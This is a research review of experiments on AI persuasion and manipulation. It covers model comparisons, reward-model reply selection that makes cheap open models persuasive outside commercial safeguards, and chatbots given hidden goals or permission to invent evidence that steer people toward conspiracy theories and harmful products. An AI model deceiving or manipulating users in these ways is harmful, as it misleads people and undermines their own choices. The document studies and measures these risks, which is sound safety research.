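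The review and the 2026 study tested quite different things. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025, and nine of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models. In seven comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, and a person with enough time can write one as good as the model's.

The results of the 12 comparisons also varied far more than chance would explain. To find out why, the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for the AI model, the format and the topic together. In that analysis, AI did about half an SD worse relative to humans in single messages than in live conversations, a large difference. The coefficients imply that a GPT-4 model in a live political conversation would have an advantage of about 0.22 SD over humans, while one of the Claude models of the time would have none.

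This analysis uses five explanatory factors for only 12 results, which is too little data. It also found that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models once format and topic were held constant, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that the model may be fitting noise. The analysis supports the idea that format matters, but the half SD estimate is too unreliable to take literally.

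Format can't be the whole explanation, because some of the live conversations in the review also showed no advantage for AI. Newer models probably account for part of the change. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested a Claude model in live political conversations and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between it and human-made campaign videos. When they repeated the test with models from mid-2025, all of them were more persuasive than the videos. The participants differed somewhat between the two experiments, but the platform, the type of video and one of the issues were the same.

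The increase from 10 points in the *Science* study to 13 in the 2026 experiments may not mean that models became more persuasive. The later experiments used only the most effective instructions and positions that champion debaters had picked as easy to argue, and both choices would raise the figure on their own.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) cites a newer review, the AI Trials Observatory, which researchers update as new trials appear. The Observatory covers randomized trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs, which is different from how persuasive it is. A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory and one that talks someone into it may be equally persuasive, but they have opposite effects on accuracy. The Observatory therefore can't simply replace the 2025 meta-analysis as a comparison of AI with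 humans.

### Differences between models

Claude models from Anthropic have come out on top in two separate research programs. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the increase in support for the chatbot's side, per 100 people, was:

| Model | Tuition for immigrants | Against a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
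| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points, so the order of models with similar scores means little. Claude's lead is more credible because it appeared on both issues and again in November 2025, when Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 new participants. Grok was again the least persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best in the 2026 experiments against human experts.

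None of the models in Chen and colleagues' first experiment refused to argue for its assigned side. A campaign could therefore use whichever model persuades best, at least on mainstream policies like those tested.

Larger models are generally more persuasive, but size poorly predicts the differences between leading products. In the *Science* study, models trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points more. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the models that companies had prepared for release in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and presumably equally large, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

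The likely reason is the training that companies give a model after its basic training. Companies often update this later training, sometimes without changing the product's name, so a measurement of one version may not apply to the version people use a few months later.

### Who moved more and who moved less

The AI's advantage over human persuaders was broad. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues split participants into 49 overlapping subgroups based on 14 characteristics, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The AI had a significant lead in 45 of these subgroups, and the lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp. It also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. After a correction for the number of tests, the size of the lead varied reliably with only two characteristics, how far people agreed at the start and how much they knew about the issue.

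The AI's lead over the humans was largest among people who disagreed at the start. It was 8.7 pp for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for someone at the 75th. Part of this difference may arise because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale. But of those who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of humans.

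Some of the people who crossed the midpoint may have started just below it or might have crossed it without any persuasion, so this result doesn't show that the AI overturned half of all firm convictions. The difference between the AI and the humans, about 16.5 percentage points, is more trustworthy because people in both groups had the same opportunity to change their views without being persuaded.

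In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked participants for their view, allowed no neutral answers, and had the chatbot argue the other side. The models were persuasive in both directions, so their success doesn't depend on pushing people toward the more popular policy.

Knowledge made a smaller difference. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 pp for those at the 75th. This is the closest these experiments come to testing how experts would respond, but it is limited evidence. The lead could be smaller among knowledgeable people because the AI moved them less or because humans moved them more. Also, someone at the 75th percentile of an online sample probably knows much less about, say, energy policy than an official who works on it.

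Trust in AI may matter more than knowledge. *Just the Facts* (2026) combined three experiments in which a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory with 1,697 people, while another 897 were in control groups. Participants had rated their trust in new AI technologies such as ChatGPT from 1 to 7. For each additional point of trust, the conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 2 points more on a 0–100 scale (confidence interval 1.25 to 2.95). If the relationship is linear, belief fell about 12 points more among people with the most trust than among those with the least. However, the experiments did not assign trust at random, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade.

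## What happens during the conversation

In the *Science* study, a conversation was more persuasive than a static message by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues didn't test a static message as long as a whole conversation, so they couldn't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of the extra text.

A smaller experiment, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), had 266 adults in the United States each spend at least ten minutes on an assigned controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their own view and could search the web. The others debated GPT-4o, which took the opposite side. Opinions changed by an average of 0.75 steps on a five-point scale among the readers and 0.87 among those who debated a standard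 chatbot. The difference was not statistically significant.

This result is consistent with the *Science* study. A difference of 0.12 steps corresponds to about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, the same advantage as in that study, but groups of just over 80 people are too small to detect it. Jiang and colleagues also counted movement in either direction, so participants who moved away from the chatbot's position added to the average.

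### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared ways of making chatbots more persuasive. They used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and the AI's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in basic training | +1.6 pp | Higher in larger models, if later training was the same |
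| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp over a basic prompt | −16 pp for the newer GPT-4o, compared with other prompts |
| Personalisation | +0.4 pp | – |

The researchers trained a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a large company's product or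 being limited by its safeguards. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Among the eight prompts, the instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques from research on human campaigning did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experiences.

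The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, from adding the participant's opening opinion to the prompt to training a reward model on demographic and political data. None added more than 1 point. A chatbot already sees what the person writes, so a profile may add little.

Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points. Chatbots of this kind made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

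But the persuasion doesn't seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model that it could invent evidence, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies may instead result from making so many claims. Participants were poor at noticing the inaccuracies. In the later experiments against human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

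### Slowing the AI down

If a large volume of information persuades people, AI has an advantage over human experts because it writes much faster. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made a slowed version of the AI, delaying each reply by about 92 seconds and aiming for an average of 51 words. Their human debaters had written 54 words per reply, in about 95 seconds, while the AI at normal speed wrote 294 words in under a second.

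The models didn't keep to the requested length, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of data collection, for example, it would have to average 42 over the second half to reach 51:

(51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42

The slowed AI wrote 55 words per message. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. Both held conversations of about 6.5 turns, so people leaving early doesn't explain the lost lead. Assignment was random, so the restrictions must have caused the loss.

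The reason for this is less clear. Participants gave the slowed AI ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. These results fit the explanation that AI persuades through the amount of information it supplies.

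Across 13 groups of conversations, with both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. This doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. The groups also differed in message length and speed, the persuader's skill and, in the AI groups, the model. Averaging over hundreds of conversations also removes most of the differences between individuals, so 13 averages can lie close to a line even if the number of claims poorly predicts how a particular person will respond.

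One comparison fits the explanation poorly. After coaching, the debaters made 54 percent more claims, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

Before coaching, the debaters made about 3 claims to the unrestricted AI's 37 and trailed it by 6.0 points, which is roughly 1.7 points per doubling of claims. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2.3 points, which is outside the confidence interval. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or something other than claims may have helped them.

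The slowed AI also differed from the normal one in ways unrelated to information. Participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, and a 92-second wait gives people time to think of counterarguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues themselves suggest that long, rapid messages may leave less opportunity to evaluate each claim.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Researchers could isolate the effect of the number of claims by holding length and speed constant and randomly assigning the AI to make, say, 4 or 12 claims.

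### How much people argue back

People may also respond differently when they believe they are talking with a machine. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, participants had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so people may have seen little point in trying to change its mind.

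This can explain only part of AI's lead over human experts, since participants in those experiments weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Some probably guessed, though, especially when a 300-word reply arrived within a second. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, that may be another reason the slowed AI was less persuasive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found the reverse pattern in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Before ChatGPT tried to correct this view in a three-round conversation, some participants read a warning that its training data leaned toward the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam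 Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a message about bias, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest such message, it fell by 0.86 points, so persuasion was 28 percent lower (confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who fully reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. Participants who had read this message also wrote more and argued more during the conversation.

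Both experiments fit the idea that arguing back protects people, but neither randomly assigned how much participants argued. A belief that the chatbot is biased could make people argue more and, separately, make them trust its evidence less. The message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also had a drawback, because it protected people's mistaken views from an AI instructed to be truthful.

A more general warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60). One experiment used GPT-4.1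 and housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 and 15 political questions. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional benefit.

The evidence that the warning reduced persuasion is stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction. The 48 percent figure depends heavily on how the results are combined. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning reduced this by an average of 2.1 points, or about 25 percent. The two percentages differ because averaging percentages weights the issues differently from averaging points. The study also had no group without a persuasive conversation, so some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary drift. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

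Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on general trust in AI, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's message lowered it slightly, perhaps because the message accused a particular chatbot of favoring political opponents. It isn't yet clear whether Orchinik and Rand's warning would also make people resist accurate corrections, since both of their experiments concerned political questions with reasonable arguments on each side.

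In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The exercise improved their knowledge of AI and made them less susceptible to persuasion. But neither their measured knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted how much they were persuaded, so the exercise must have worked for some other reason, which nobody has identified yet.

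### Following beliefs from turn to turn

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when people change their minds. Someone who jumps 30 points after the first message and then drifts back 15 gets the same score as someone who moves steadily by 15.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that asks for a rating after every message from the persuader. Participants first rated a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued against their position in messages of up to 300 characters. Most conversations lasted four turns.

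In one part of the study, 84 people discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid." An algorithm sorted them into two groups by how their ratings changed during the conversation. One group of 44 people ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 people moved a long way early on, then partly drifted back, and ended about 44 points closer. The average across all 84 people was about 23 points, which describes neither group well.

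The researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, and it would have done so even if people varied smoothly from stubborn to easily persuaded. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ mainly in how far people's views moved overall. People who strongly agreed with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot, perhaps partly because their ratings had more room to drop. Asking for a rating after every message may also make people stick more closely to their earlier answers.

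Jiang and colleagues tracked changes in opinion without interrupting the conversation. They had GPT-4.1 judge whether each side's position had changed between one of its messages and its next. Human reviewers agreed with about 90 percent of these judgments. The share of human turns that showed a change in position fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further turn. Some conversations ran to more than 20 turns, but the late turns come only from people who chose to keep talking, and these people may not represent all participants.

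The chatbot changed its position more than the participants did, moving 1.19 steps on the five-point scale compared with their 0.87. When the chatbot had information about the participant, it moved 1.48 steps and the participant 0.93. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. A chatbot that merely starts out with an opinion may concede much of it. In PersuasionTrace, by contrast, the prompt instructed GPT-5 to argue only for its assigned side, without hedging.

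### How a belief network updates

Moore and colleagues also used PersuasionTrace to test a simulated participant built on a Bayesian network. The network connects beliefs so that a change in one changes the probability of others. For example, someone who comes to believe that social media shorten attention spans should also find it more likely that social media make people stupid.

To build a network, one language model proposes four beliefs that could explain why people accept or reject a claim, and draws the links between them. A second model estimates how likely an American adult is to hold each combination of these beliefs. The researchers use these estimates to calculate the strength of each link, then remove unclear links and any beliefs that don't affect whether people accept the claim.

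The simulated participant processes each message in three steps. First, a language model splits the message into at most five arguments and rates each for direction, relevance to particular beliefs, and use of logic, emotion or authority. Next, the network updates its probabilities. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

An invented network with a single supporting belief illustrates the update. The supporting belief, B, is "social media shorten attention spans", and the belief it supports, T, is "social media are making people stupid". B starts with a probability of 50 percent. T has a probability of 70 percent if B is true and 30 percent if B is false, so T starts at 50 percent overall.

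The persuader, who is arguing for T, now cites a study in support of B. Suppose the language model gives the argument a direction score p of 0.9, where 1 means full support for the persuader's goal and 0.5 means neutral. Suppose also that its relevance r to B is 0.8 and that its rhetorical force φ is 1.5. This force depends on how well the style of the argument suits the simulated person, since some respond to logic and others to emotion or authority. The calculation is:

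strength = (φ / 3) × r = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

direction = 2 × (p − 0.5) = 0.8

multiplier = 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32

The network multiplies the probability of every combination in which B is true by 1.32. The four probabilities then add up to 1.16, so it divides each by 1.16 to make them add up to 1.

| Combination | Before | After multiplying | After dividing by 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B true, T true | 0.35 | 0.462 | 0.398 |
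| B true, T false | 0.15 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| B false, T true | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| B false, T false | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.302 |

The two rows in which B is true now add up to 56.9 percent, so belief in B has risen from 50 to 56.9 percent. The two rows in which T is true add up to 52.8 percent, so the argument has also raised belief in T by 2.8 points, even though stupidity never came up in it. An equally strong counterargument would divide by 1.32 instead and cancel the change.

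More arguments for B would raise belief in T further, but never above 70 percent, because T is only 70 percent likely even if B is certain. To raise it above that, the persuader would have to target the link between B and T, a different belief, or T itself.

### How well simulated participants match people

Simulated participants are attractive because they cost little and can't be harmed. Researchers usually tell a language model to play a participant and report the participant's beliefs. Moore and colleagues compared their network with two such models and gave one of the models a description of the related beliefs.

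| Test | Network | Plain language model | Language model with belief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, from 0 to 100 (real people: 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Difference between arguing for and against a claim, in points | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim, in points | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 |

The last row compares GPT-5 with a persuader that wrote the same sentence every turn, "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The language models' beliefs changed more in response to this sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, the plain model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet barely changed when GPT-5 argued against it. When the other persuader repeated that the claim was false, the model's belief rose from 3 to 92 percent instead of falling.

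Such errors also affect comparisons between persuaders. With the language models as participants, the repeated sentence ranked first or second among six persuaders, ahead of most of the leading AI models, but with the network it ranked last. A developer who used the language models to train a persuasive chatbot, or to check whether one was dangerously persuasive, could draw badly wrong conclusions.

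The evidence that the network resembles people is weaker than the evidence against the alternatives. Moore and colleagues used another language model, rather than people, to rate human-likeness. They also didn't test the repeated sentence on real participants, so it is reasonable to assume that it wouldn't persuade them, but the study didn't show this.

In a further test, the researchers gave the simulations the starting beliefs of real participants and compared the outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both language models. Predicting each participant's outcome from that of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. Two real people can differ from the average in opposite directions, so a prediction near the average often misses by less than another person's answer does. The simulations' lower error therefore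 doesn't show that they are more humanlike than real people. The test covered only one claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conditions, GPT-4o was pursuing a hidden goal. Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. This task is easier than simulating a participant because the models didn't have to invent what the person would say.

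The models' predicted changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, far better than chance. Existing tools for detecting manipulation had almost no correlation with the actual changes. On average, the models' predictions were less than 3 points too high or too low, although some models consistently overestimated the change and GPT-4o underestimated it. Adding people's demographics and personality scores noticeably improved the predictions of only one of the four models.

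The models predicted individuals' changes poorly. Their typical error, which gives large misses more weight, was 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would have produced an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. The best model, GPT-4o, reduced this error by only about a tenth.

However, a persuader may not need accurate predictions for individuals. The reward model in the *Science* study only had to pick the best of a dozen drafts, and this made open models 2.3 points more persuasive with real people.

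## Measuring manipulation separately from persuasion

A chatbot that lies can change people's beliefs about as much as one that tells the truth. Researchers therefore can't tell from the size of a belief change whether the chatbot manipulated anyone, and they also have to examine how it argued.

### True and false arguments about conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side randomly assigned. In three of the studies, it was allowed to invent evidence for its side. An AI with web search rated 91 percent of the theories false.

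The table shows how many points the average belief moved toward the chatbot's side. A separate study tested each version of GPT-4o, and the fourth study tested the other four models.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
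| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it was about as persuasive arguing for a theory as arguing against it. Participants' impressions wouldn't have exposed the lies. In the first study, they rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 compared with 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also found the chatbot more collaborative when it promoted the theory. One difference favored the truth, though. After hearing the case against their theory, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent after hearing the case for it.

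None of the studies had a group without a persuasive conversation, so ordinary drift may have affected the figure for each direction. But drift can't explain the gap of about 26 points between the two groups in the first study.

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell by more than 60 percent, while its effect when arguing against one barely changed. Part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which it didn't really argue for the theory. In these conversations, it often started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's.

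The third study had new participants, who were 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Age could have affected the comparison, but the younger group responded to arguments against the theories much as the older one had.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to be accurate. When asked to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in 15.6 percent. The other three models in that study mostly complied. Among those three, the models that lied more weren't consistently more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but raised belief less. Three models are too few to establish whether lying helps a model persuade, but the *Science* study also found that permission to invent evidence didn't make a chatbot more persuasive.

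After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The correction came immediately, so this result doesn't show that a correction weeks later would work as well. It also included an admission of deception, which people misled outside an experiment rarely get.

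Costello and colleagues also had participants in the fourth study write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After arguments against a theory, the percentage of people who would publicly share a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After arguments for it, the percentage rose by at most about 9 points with any of the four models, and no rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

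### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a chatbot used manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much it changed people's beliefs and behavior (efficacy). They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

About a third of the participants saw only the slanted information cards, and the rest talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal. Under "explicit steering", the chatbot had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", it had the goal but no instructions to use those techniques, and it had instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone.

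The tasks differed by subject:

- **Public policy:** Participants gave their view on a policy, such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public places. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** Participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra £1, which might double or halve.
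- **Health:** Participants chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional, which participants didn't know when they made these choices.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the favored side moved at least halfway from their starting point to that end of the scale, so a person who started at 60 had to reach 80. A flip from 49 to 51 counted as much as one from 10 to 90, and a drop from 90 to 55 didn't count at all. The results therefore can't be converted into average changes in points.

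The percentages below come from the study's raw counts. The odds ratios compare each chatbot with the cards, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 1, the data don't clearly show a difference.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit | Explicit | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
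| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
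| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

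The chatbots changed beliefs far more in finance than in any other area. Behavior changed less than belief, and the increase in staked bonuses is hard to interpret because participants staked the money on their own final division between the funds, whichever fund they preferred. The chatbot may have made them more confident in their choice without persuading them to prefer the fund it promoted.

People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks. But the researchers combined the conditions for these comparisons, so the results don't establish whether the chatbot affected people in India more or less than the cards did.

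### Why more manipulation didn't mean more success

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate or invent a danger
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- doubt about the person's surroundings, such as the news media or other people
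- doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Even so, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots.

The extra manipulation may still have had an effect. By the raw counts, the difference in flipped beliefs could be anything from about 3 points in favor of non-explicit steering to 10 points in favor of explicit steering. Explicit steering did at least as well on all 12 outcomes across the three subjects, and significantly better on three. Those three were in finance and health, where the researchers didn't measure the cues. The policy results support the narrower conclusion that more than tripling the share of manipulative replies brought little or no extra success.

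Individual cues also had mixed results. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change participants' beliefs and behavior. Conversations that maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to change their beliefs. (The researchers revised these correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.)

The chatbot may have appealed to fear and guilt because a participant was already resisting, in which case the failure to persuade led to the cues. The researchers also made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the cues could show which ones work.

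The cue counts are uncertain. The model judge was right on 95 percent of clear examples labeled by experts. It agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed more with the judge than with the lay raters, but still only at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The large difference between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is therefore more trustworthy than either figure.

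Replacing people with simulated participants also changed the rates. The judge then found cues in 64.5 percent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering. A developer relying on simulations would have overestimated how often the chatbot manipulated the people in these experiments.

### Why the health result depends on its baseline

The chatbots seem least effective in health because the cards they were compared with were unusually persuasive there. The cards flipped 46 percent of opposing preferences in health, compared with 35 percent in finance and 31 percent in policy. The explicitly steered chatbot flipped a larger share in health than in policy (55 and 49 percent), but its odds ratio was lower in health (1.42 and 2.10). If the health cards had flipped only the same share as the policy cards, the odds ratio in health would have been about 2.7.

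The health cards showed reviews supposedly written by focus group members, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarized search results. Participants may have found other users' experiences especially convincing.

The cards are probably only part of the explanation, because the non-explicitly steered chatbot was also weak on health. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made its replies less engaging. A different model or different cards could easily change the order of the three subjects.

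### How Google used the results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the company's critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It also stayed below the alert threshold, which is meant to flag models that might reach the critical level before their next full assessment.

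The safety framework addresses harmful outcomes, so this decision was based on efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues added the propensity results later. Under this approach, a model that tried to manipulate people more often without having more effect on their beliefs or behavior would be no closer to the critical level, even though each attempt would still wrong its target.

Version 3.1 of the framework later added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, meant to capture significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind did not add one for manipulation.

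### Hidden objectives

A comparison with slanted cards doesn't show how people would have chosen with honest help. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared manipulative chatbots with one instructed to act in the user's interest. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imagined situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others chose how to respond to emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

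Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. For products, one harmful option probably didn't exist, one was over budget, and one had a low initial price but costly subscription fees. Participants rated all four options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

One version of GPT-4o gave neutral help. A second tried to steer people toward a particular harmful option and was told it would earn 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and also received a list of 11 manipulation strategies from psychology.

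| Result | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: shift to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: shift to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: shift to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shift to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

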